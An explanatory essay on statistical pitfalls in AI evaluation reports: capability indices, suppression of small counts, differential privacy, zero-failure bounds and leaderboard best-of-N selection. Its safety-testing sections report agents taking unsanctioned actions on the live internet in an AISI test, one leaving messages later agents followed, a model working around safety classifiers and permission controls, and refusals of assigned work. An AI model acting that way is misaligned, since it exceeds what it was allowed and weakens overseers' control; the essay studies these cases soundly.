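AI researchers face a similar choice when they combine many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which ranks AI models by their results on dozens of benchmarks. Most models have results on only some of these benchmarks, so the index has to compare models that may have few in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α that determines how sharply scores rise with capability:

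expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Benchmarks that several models have taken make it possible to compare the others. For example, if one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has taken benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 help to place all three on one scale.

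For the original analysis, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The scores covered about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, or around seven benchmarks per model.

The minimum limits how much a single odd score can distort a model's ECI. On the index's current scale, the expected score on one benchmark, WeirdML, rises by about two percentage points for each ECI point. If a technical fault lowered a model's WeirdML score by ten percentage points, and the model had taken no other test, its ECI would be about five points too low. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. With four equally informative scores, the same fault would lower the model's ECI by only a little over one point.

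When Ho and colleagues varied their minimum, the estimates of capability stayed similar, though a lower minimum produced more outliers, models with much higher or lower estimates than expected. This is good evidence that the rule did not distort the scores of models that met the minimum, but weaker evidence about models that had too few scores under any version of the rule, which are unlikely to be a random sample. An Epoch researcher commenting on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that the group tends to test frontier models first, so "coverage for smaller models is spottier". Developers can also choose which scores to report, which the paper tests separately.

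The starting date of the data seems to have mattered more than the minimum. The main analysis used results from 2023 onwards and found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. Adding about 100 older results cut the estimate to 0.42, a reduction of almost a quarter. Progress may really have been slower before 2023, and Ho and colleagues warn that the early data are sparse. Still, extending the two trends for three years would produce noticeably different forecasts.

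Epoch AI has since changed the minimum. According to its *Methodology*, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for random guessing and known errors in the tests. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those outside that range. Epoch AI's short descriptions of the index still mention only a minimum of four benchmarks, which it defends as a way to keep the scores "both stable and fair". The index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

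The new range makes statistical sense, because a score near 0% or 100% reveals little about how weak or strong a model is. But the rule now depends on a model's scores as well as how many it has. A model with ten scores, seven of them above 90%, would not qualify, while a weaker model with four middling scores would. Very weak models could also be excluded if they scored close to zero on most of the newer tests. Since Epoch concentrates on frontier models and keeps adding harder benchmarks, the rule probably excludes more weak models than strong ones.

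It could also introduce a slight form of the bias that small-count rules cause. A weak model whose fourth-best score should be about 10% will enter the index if luck raises that score to 11% and be left out if it falls to 9%. Weak models that only just qualify will therefore look slightly better than they are, and strong models near the upper limit will look slightly worse for the same reason. The bias should be small because it affects only borderline models and the fit uses all of a qualifying model's scores.

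A missing model has little effect on a trend in the highest scores unless it is a record-holder, in which case the trend is too low until its results arrive. Arena's 1,000-vote minimum can cause a similar delay for new models. Epoch's cybersecurity index includes some models that have no general score, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. One is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so a reader who checked only the general ranking would not know that Epoch had any results for it.

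## Hiding one cell means hiding others

The rules in the last two sections treat each cell separately. But in a table with totals, readers can recover a single hidden cell by subtracting the visible cells from the total. To keep the number confidential, publishers therefore hide other cells too, including some that pass the threshold. Statisticians call this complementary suppression.

Suppose a developer reviews a sample of its users' conversations and counts those in which the model gave harmful help.

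| | English | Polish | Icelandic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 | 12 | 6 | 58 |
| Weapons | 25 | 15 | 11 | 51 |
| Self-harm | 31 | 18 | 14 | 63 |
| Total | 96 | 45 | 31 | 172 |

A conversation in a language with few speakers could point to a particular person, so the developer hides counts below ten. Only the count of six Icelandic fraud failures is that low. If the developer hides just that cell, a reader can calculate it from the rest of the fraud row (58 − 40 − 12 = 6). Hiding the Polish 12 as well protects the row, but the Icelandic column still gives 31 − 11 − 14 = 6. If the developer also hides the 11, the 12 is the only blank in the Polish column, so a reader can calculate it (45 − 15 − 18 = 12) and then use the fraud row to get the 6. The developer therefore has to hide the 15 too, leaving a rectangle of four blanks.

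The table now hides 44 of the 172 failures to protect six. The totals for each hazard and each language are still correct, but readers can no longer compare Polish with Icelandic on fraud or weapons, while the English column is complete. Choosing the smallest cells to hide keeps more failures visible, but it removes most of the detail from the smaller languages. Readers also can't assume that a blank means a low number, since three of the four blanks are above the threshold.

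The Arkansas Department of Health treats complementary suppression as a last resort because it removes figures that staff could otherwise publish and takes a lot of work. The developer could instead merge Polish and Icelandic into one column with 18, 26 and 32 failures, without suppressing any cells. Readers would then lose the separate self-harm figures and the two language totals, which remain visible when only the rectangle of cells is hidden.

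Complementary suppression is necessary only for confidentiality. If the developer hid the 6 because it was too noisy to be useful, letting a reader recover it would do no harm.

### What readers can still work out

If the hidden Icelandic fraud count is x, the totals imply that Polish fraud is 18 − x, Icelandic weapons is 17 − x, and Polish weapons is 9 + x. None of these counts can be negative, so x must be between 0 and 17. Readers who know that the developer always publishes zeros can infer that every blank is at least 1, which narrows the range to between 1 and 16.

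For larger tables, statisticians use linear programming to find the highest and lowest values a hidden cell could have while satisfying a set of linear equations and limits. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting confidential statistics, calls this range the feasibility interval. The table's publisher calculates it for each sensitive cell and hides more cells if an interval is too narrow.

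Linear programming allows fractional counts, but the number of failures is always whole. This makes no difference in a two-way table like the one above. In a table with three or more dimensions, such as hazard, language and month, the calculated range can be wider than the true one, so a publisher may overestimate the protection. *Compressed polytopes and statistical disclosure limitation* examines when the two ranges agree.

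Counting the blanks is a quicker check. *Data Security Equals Graph Connectivity* proves that each row or column of a protected table has either no hidden cells or at least two. But a table can pass this check and still reveal a hidden value. Suppose one rectangle of blanks covers rows 1 and 2 in columns 1 and 2, another covers rows 3 and 4 in columns 3 and 4, and a ninth blank is in row 1, column 3. Every row and column has at least two blanks, but a reader can add up the missing amounts in rows 1 and 2, subtract the missing amounts in columns 1 and 2, and get the exact value of the ninth cell.

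### Finding the cheapest cells to hide

Four rectangles in the developer's table include the 6, and they would conceal 44, 50, 82 or 91 failures. The one that conceals 50 gives slightly more protection, with a range of 0 to 18.

In a table this small, the developer can check every option. But a table of 20 hazards and 20 languages has 400 cells, and the number of ways to choose which of the other 399 to hide has 121 digits. Finding the safe choice that hides the least information is strongly NP-hard, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known method always finds it quickly in large tables. Checking whether a given choice is safe is much easier, at least in two-way tables, where fast network-flow methods give the range of possible values for each hidden cell. A publisher with a large table may therefore settle for a pattern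 it knows is safe but hides more than necessary.

Suppression can hide much of a dataset. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a set of US statistics on jobs and pay. This estimate comes from *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) and appears to include both the sensitive figures and the ones hidden to protect them.

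### Outside knowledge and second tables

The range of 0 to 17 applies only if the reader has nothing but this table. Because the four blanks depend on each other, anyone who learns one can calculate the rest. If the developer mentions in a blog post that there were 30 Polish failures outside the weapons category, a reader can subtract 30 from 45 to get the hidden 15, and then work out the 11 and the 6.

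Publishers can also accidentally expose each other's hidden cells. The American employment data has 54 owners, including the states, and each can publish statistics about its own part. Webb and colleagues warn that one state's release, combined with the federal tables, could reveal hidden figures for another state. Something similar could happen if an AI developer and an outside tester each published a table from the same conversations but hid different cells.

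### Figures from a handful of companies

So far each cell has been a count of events, but some tables give sums of amounts that companies report, such as sales or wages. A large sum can still reveal one company's figure. If only two mining companies operate in a region, each can subtract its own sales from the regional total to get the other's. Agencies therefore commonly require at least three contributors, but three may not be enough if one is much larger than the rest.

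Under the dominance rule, a cell is unsafe if its n largest contributions make up more than k% of the total. Suppose four AI companies tell an industry body how many accounts they banned for attempted misuse, and the body publishes only the total:

| Company | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| A | 700 |
| B | 240 |
| C | 40 |
| D | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The two largest contributions make up 94% of the total, so the cell is unsafe under a rule with n = 2 and k = 90. Company B can subtract its own 240 from the total and conclude that A banned at most 760 accounts, which is only 9% above the real figure.

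Checking only the largest company's share isn't enough. In an example from SDCTools, the total is 100,000 and the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest has only half the total, but the second can estimate its rival's figure to within 2%. SDCTools therefore recommends the p% rule, which directly tests how good the second company's estimate would be. If the contributions are x₁, x₂ and so on from largest to smallest, and X is their total, the cell is unsafe when

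X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

In the banned-accounts example, the left side is 60 and, with p = 10, the right side is 70, so the total is unsafe.

Listing the individual figures without names would protect the companies even less. Anyone who knows which company has by far the most users could guess who banned 700 accounts. California's anonymised incident reports could have the same weakness if only a few companies contribute to them. An adviser or auditor who already knows three of the four companies' figures can subtract them from the total to get the fourth.

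A table can also appear to have more contributors than it does. Agencies often have to count a company's branches as one contributor before applying these rules, and AI evaluators should do the same with a developer's models. A total for ten models from two developers therefore has only two contributors.

An agency can publish a cell it would otherwise hide if the companies concerned agree. In foreign trade statistics, agencies traditionally protect only the companies that ask, because the standard rules would hide too much of the tables. Seeking permission could work well for AI, where an industry body would need it from only a few companies, but those with the worst figures would have the most reason to refuse.

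### Minimums in Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic introduced its tool for studying Claude conversations, now called Anthropic Insights, in *Clio* (2024). In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic defends the tool's minimum numbers of conversations and accounts by saying that each insight should represent "a meaningful diversity of users".

Anthropic's August 2026 appendix gives no figure for either minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would remove. It also reports, from tests on a local copy of Clio, that a minimum cluster size does not by itself guarantee privacy.

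If the minimum were 50 conversations, a sample of 250,000 could reveal only uses that make up at least one in 5,000. A kind of misuse half as common would produce about 25 conversations and fall below the minimum, however dangerous it was. The account minimum could also hide misuse by one very active person. If someone had 500 conversations about building a weapon, all from one account, those conversations would meet the conversation minimum but not the account minimum.

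Anthropic merges some small clusters instead of dropping them, and warns that the merged clusters can combine distinct activities. It also says that cluster names tend to emphasize the most worrying conversations. If Anthropic merged 20 conversations about stealing passwords with 40 about ordinary computer security, readers might see all 60 under an alarming name. If the name described the ordinary work, they would not see the misuse.

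Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team when the tool finds violations of Anthropic's policies, according to the company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A cluster that the tool has dropped is presumably missing from that data, so the team would need other monitoring to find it.

Anthropic doesn't always use complementary suppression. Its appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining user must have shown high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organization. That seems reasonable, because each study uses a random sample and outsiders don't know whose conversations are in it. A table of all births in a county is riskier, since a neighbour knows that a particular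 mother is included. Arkansas makes a similar distinction for surveys, where the risk is lower when a smaller share of the population is sampled.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has separate minimums for places. Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, which covers a week in November 2025, sets them at 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. The third-party dashboard *AI Economic Pulse* lists the same figures for February 2026.

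The dashboard describes these minimums as privacy protections, but Anthropic applies them only after producing the raw file, so they may do more for reliability than for privacy. If 20 of a country's 200 conversations are about one task, the 95% confidence interval for that task's share is about 7% to 15%, which is wide but still informative.

The same dataset labels conversations "not_classified" if Anthropic either filtered them out for privacy or could not classify them. A country with many of these might have a lot of rare uses or a lot of vague conversations, and readers can't tell which. Oregon's health analysts avoid this ambiguity by marking each blank with its reason. A chart in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead groups occupations that have small samples with others that have similar exposure to AI. This keeps their data in the results but hides any differences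 within the group.

### Adding noise instead of leaving blanks

Publishers can also protect people by slightly changing every number at random. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. In its basic form, it requires that for any possible result,

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it)

and the same with the two sides swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more privacy but needs more noise.

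Suppose the developer publishes the first table with ε = 0.5 and each person contributes at most one failure. A standard method adds noise that changes each count by no more than about six 95% of the time. The 40 English fraud failures would usually appear as a number between 34 and 46, and the six Icelandic ones as a number between 0 and 12. An error of six is 15% of the English count but as large as the whole Icelandic count. If one person could account for 20 failures, the noise would have to be about 20 times as large to give the same protection.

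The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so it avoids the upward bias of small-count rules. It also protects data better than suppression does when a second table is published. Each new release uses more of the privacy budget, but the publisher can calculate the combined privacy loss. With suppression, one unexpected figure can let readers work out the hidden cells.

Bias can return when the publisher adjusts the results, for example by removing negative numbers and making the totals agree. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census and tested successive versions on 2010 data. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2022) used three of these versions to calculate rates of death before age 65 in small areas of Massachusetts. The early versions understated Black populations, which inflated their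 death rates and exaggerated the gap between Black and white residents. All three versions still showed the broad pattern of inequality, and the 2022 version performed about as well as the original census counts.

The improvement came partly from a much weaker formal privacy guarantee. The Bureau changed how it cleaned up the data, but it also raised the privacy budget, ε, for population counts from 4 to 20.82. Because ε is an exponent, the theoretical limit on one person's influence rose from a factor of about 55 to about a billion. This is a worst case across many tables, and the practical risk to any one person may be far lower.

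Differential privacy also works poorly for totals that depend on a few large companies. Webb and colleagues give the example of Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000 employees. Adding enough noise to hide one employee would still reveal the resort's size too precisely, while adding enough to hide the whole resort would make the regional figures meaningless. They propose hiding each company's exact figure within a range that depends on its size, without trying to hide that the company is in the data. The same approach might suit the banned-accounts example, since everyone already knows who the large AI companies are.

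Clio's developers considered formal privacy guarantees, such as differential privacy, hard to apply because the tool produces written descriptions as well as counts. However, another system for summarizing conversations, URANIA, does offer such guarantees, according to Annamalai and colleagues.

But even a well-designed system would struggle to report very rare misuse. If three conversations in a sample concerned a particular weapon, noise of up to six in either direction would make that count hard to distinguish from zero. If all three came from one user, a system that protects each user would have to make the published result almost equally likely whether or not that person had used the model.

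## What a zero or a blank means in a safety test

A category in a safety report may show no failures for four quite different reasons. The developer may have tested the model and found none, or found some and withheld the number. It may have run so few trials that it judged the result too thin to report. Or it may never have run the test. In this example, a developer tests three kinds of harmful request and doesn't get round to a fourth:

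| Kind of request | What happened | Entry in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | No failures in 1,000 prompts | 0 |
| Malware | 40 failures in 1,000 prompts, withheld for security | – |
| Stalking | One failure in eight prompts, too few to report | – |
| Election deception | No test | – |

The three dashes look the same, but the developer knows very different things about each category. The malware failure rate is about 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the stalking rate runs from 2% to 47%, and nobody has measured the election rate. If a written summary states that the developer has no failures to report in these four areas, many readers will assume that the model passed four tests.

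Only the fraud result is evidence of safety, and its strength depends on the number of prompts. A rule that hides zeros, like the one CDC WONDER used from 2011 to 2023, would replace that result with a dash too.

### How much a zero rules out

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

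(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 43 | 6.7% | 67,000 |
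| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

If the true failure rate were above 6.7%, a 43-trial test would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Zero failures in 43 trials therefore puts an upper bound of 6.7% on the rate, with 95% confidence, but doesn't estimate the rate, since a model that never fails would give the same result. Even a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses, and a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one in a million.

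The last column assumes that real uses resemble the test prompts. If every test prompt was a harmful request, but only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, a 0.3% failure rate would produce about three failures in a million uses rather than 3,000.

A zero can also be weaker evidence of safety than a small positive number. If one model has no failures in 20 trials and another has three in 1,000, a table will show 0% and 0.3%. The first model's true failure rate could be as high as 14%, while the second's is unlikely to exceed 0.9%.

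Standard error bars hide this problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual formula for the standard error of a rate x,

√(x(1 − x)/n)

equals zero whenever x is 0% or 100%. A chart that uses it will draw no error bar on a clean result, even after three trials. Across the full range of success rates, the 95% intervals in their simulated 100-question tests contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

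Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson method or a Bayesian interval instead. For 43 clean trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 8.2%, a little wider than the bound in the table because it allows for error in both directions. The Bayesian method starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. After 43 clean trials, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 6.6%. That starting point is pessimistic for a failure that experts expect to be rare, but a more optimistic one would let the developer's expectations shape the result.

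### Similar prompts

All these figures depend on the trials being independent. Suppose the 1,000 fraud prompts are 20 ideas, each reworded 50 times. If the model always treats the rewordings of an idea alike, the developer has run only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is 14% rather than 0.3%.

Most tests fall somewhere between those extremes. Survey statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as

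n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 50 and a ρ of only 0.1, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 170, and the bound rises to 1.8%.

A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because the tester can't see whether failures would have come in groups. The tester has to get ρ from another source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses earlier results to plan the precision of an evaluation. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, even standard errors designed for groups gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups performed well at every size they tried.

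### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the runs the models took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its investigation found no real-world harm from these actions.

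Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. That is a rate of 21%. If AISI had run the model only ten times, the chance of seeing nothing would have been

(34/43)^10 ≈ 0.096

or about one in ten. Even this is uncertain, because the 95% interval around nine in 43 runs from 11% to 35%. At the low end, a ten-run test would miss the behaviour about 30% of the time.

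OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. At that rate, about three-quarters of ten-run tests would detect no unsanctioned actions.

The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs between them, but that is too few runs to conclude that all five are safer than Mythos 5. If they had about nine runs each, the upper bound on each model's rate is 28%, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would take no such actions in nine runs about one time in eight. It is very unlikely that all five share Mythos 5's rate, but any one of them could. The overall figure of ten in 122, or 8%, is even less useful, because it is far below the rate for Mythos 5 and above the observed rate for every other model.

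The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. Some of the nine runs may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one did. If so, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, although agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions. The 21% rate comes from one hard task under permissive conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

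### Refusals and missed failures

A test can also return a zero because the model never did the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the work.

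A refusal may be a problem in itself, but a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. If a model refused 60 of 100 tasks and completed the other 40 honestly, the zero would be based on 40 trials, and the upper bound on the sabotage rate would be 7% instead of 3%. For the kinds of task it always refused, the result would be much closer to "never tested" than to "no failure found".

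The bound is also valid only if the tester notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the upper bound roughly doubles. Testers can also overlook part of the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search for past incidents missed transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

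The zero-event bound treats every passed prompt alike, although some may have nearly produced a failure. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful answer on another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

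They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output. Let Q(n) be the value of this probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold, so they fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend it to larger values of n.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If Q is that chance, −ln Q falls by a quarter between those two points, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold step, to 5.2 and then 3.9, one prompt in 10,000 would have at least a 0.6% chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 100,000 at least a 2% chance. A developer who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have reported a zero.

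To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method did less well across all the sizes tested, with 72% of forecasts falling within it. The average error across those sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. Underestimating the risk gives false reassurance, and the method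 did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance. This is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

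Even when no single prompt is very risky, the total risk can be high. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

The method assumes that people will use the model in the same way after release as in the test, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most in their experiments. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the billions that a popular model receives would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. They expect the trend to hold at that scale but haven't tested it. Their forecasts are best used to warn that a model with no failures in testing may still fail after release, and are weak evidence that a model is safe.

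### Rare cases in two system cards

Developers often describe uncommon failures in words rather than numbers. In the summary of its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's internal use caught "rare cases" of it working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls. It also mentions "very rare cases" involving subagents, which are AI agents that the model starts itself. The passage doesn't give the number of cases or sessions. Twenty cases would be one in 500 sessions if Anthropic had monitored 10,000, and one in 500,000 if it had monitored ten million.

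The same card gives exact counts for some designed tests, such as the DNA screening test. Monitoring has no fixed list of trials, so a rate is harder to define, but Anthropic could still give the number of cases. The summary also labels one result "inconclusive", which at least keeps readers from mistaking it for a pass.

In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic summarizes security results mainly by comparing models. It calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to two predecessors at resisting attacks while carrying out tasks. It also says the model had the lowest failure rate yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

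A ranking like this is hard to interpret without the number of trials. Suppose the previous best model failed two of 100 attacks and the new one failed none. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would fail none of 100 attacks about 13% of the time, so the new record could easily be luck. The new model's true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

### How people read missing values in charts

Readers may not notice that a result is missing. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) describes the feature-positive effect, a long-established finding in psychology that people detect what is present more readily than what is absent, and often overlook missing information unless someone points it out.

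Experiments with charts suggest that how a designer handles missing data affects how accurately people read the data and how much they trust it. In *Visualizing Missing Data*, Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd (2005) gave 30 people line graphs that drew missing values as zeros, left them out, or marked them. They concluded that designers need to indicate missing information. However, according to a later summary by Hayeong Song and Danielle Szafir, performance did not differ significantly between the three designs. With only about ten people per design, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. Participants preferred the explicit marks, and they answered confidently even when the graph lacked data they needed.

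In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) ran a larger study with 303 people. Each graph showed tweets per minute over an hour, and the researchers removed up to 30% of the values at random. They filled the gaps with zeros, with the average of the remaining values, or with points on a straight line between the neighbouring values. They also varied how the graph displayed the filled-in values, and in one version left them out.

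Zeros reduced accuracy most when people had to judge which half-hour had the higher average. On line graphs, 70.6% of answers were correct with zeros and 81.2% with straight-line estimates, where guessing would have scored 50%. The gap was almost as large when the researchers worked out the right answer without the filled-in values. On bar charts, the scores were 75.1% and 80.5%. When people compared rates of change on bar charts, however, they did slightly better with zeros, which Song and Szafir found surprising.

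Leaving the values out mainly lowered trust. In the averaging task on line graphs, people rated data quality at 3.6 out of 7 when the graph had gaps, and at 4.5 when it showed estimates with error bars joined to the line. Their accuracy was similar, at 74% and 76.5%. A developer who wants a report to look reliable therefore has a reason to avoid visible gaps, even if filling them does little to help readers. Song and Szafir also warn that the joined error bars seemed to keep trust high even when more data was missing, which could bias people's decisions.

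These results apply only partly to safety reports. The participants knew that some values were missing and that the researchers had estimated them. The gaps were also random, whereas a small-count rule removes low values, so filling a gap by drawing a straight line between the visible values on either side would usually give too high a number. The study also didn't test what readers infer when they suspect that someone left a result out on purpose.

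People can use information about gaps in data when they are shown it. In *Evaluating the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Data Exploration*, Song, Saket and Stasko asked participants to choose a portfolio of imaginary stocks from a scatter plot. One group never saw the stocks with missing values, while the other saw estimates for them with error bars. The second group was more aware of the missing data and did not find the task significantly more demanding. The fuller report, *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021), found that the two groups also made different decisions.

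Designers can also leave a gap and label it, which *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, calls "emptiness plus explanation". The label matters most on bar charts, because a missing bar looks the same as a bar of height zero. Without labels, a bar chart of the developer's table would appear to show all four categories with a failure rate of zero, the best possible score, including malware, which had 40 failures, and election deception, which nobody tested. Chalkbeat's *Showing what's not there* (2023), a guide from an education news outlet, describes a display that avoids this problem by separating data that states released, data they did not release and data they never collected.

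## Private testing and withdrawn scores on model leaderboards

A labelled blank in a table shows readers that a result is missing. A leaderboard gives no such sign when a developer privately tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the highest-scoring one, because the other nine were never listed. This practice is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions tested. It is likely to make the published score too high even if every vote behind it is honest.

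Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has been at the centre of the main public dispute about this practice.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena fits these votes to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single rating and assumes that only the difference between two ratings affects the chance of winning. On the usual scale,

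chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a computer fits all the ratings at once, so shared opponents link models that have never met.

Arena compares some pairs of models much more often than others, so it gives each vote on those pairs less weight. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this makes the ratings more representative but widens their confidence intervals.

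A single rating also treats all voters as one average person. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models in one order and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The leaderboard follows the majority, so its top three models are the minority's bottom three.

Arena lists only models that the public can use, but it can privately test several variants of an unreleased model, each under an anonymous label. If the developer later releases a variant, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until the variant has "enough fresh votes". Arena's April 2026 policy requires at least 20% of battles to be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

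### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating R plus an error with standard error σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that all N are below z standard errors is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance for one variant. Averaging the highest error over that distribution gives

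expected best rating = R + σ · m_N

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For two variants, m_N is exactly 1/√π, or 0.56. It rises slowly after that, to about 1.5 for ten variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

If a model's opponents are as strong as it is and their ratings are already well known, the standard error σ of its rating is about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 11 points at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and 6 points at 3,000.

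| Variants tested | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These gains are small in terms of quality, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, but scores at the top of the leaderboard are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. That is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place, so 22 points could move a model up seven places.

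This gain disappears if Arena uses only fresh votes, because the winning variant's luck in the private test doesn't make it more likely to be lucky again. Hays and colleagues make the same point, on the condition that private votes don't count towards the public ranking. If Arena pools private and fresh votes, the gain only shrinks. A 22-point gain from 1,000 private votes would fall to 11 points after 1,000 fresh votes and about seven after 2,000.

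Variants usually differ in quality too, and the part of the gain that comes from those differences remains when the chosen variant gets fresh votes. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes, which gives a sampling error of about 11 points. The measured ratings will then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, and the top-scoring variant will measure about 46 points above the average variant. On average, about 35 of those points reflect higher quality and the other 11 are luck.

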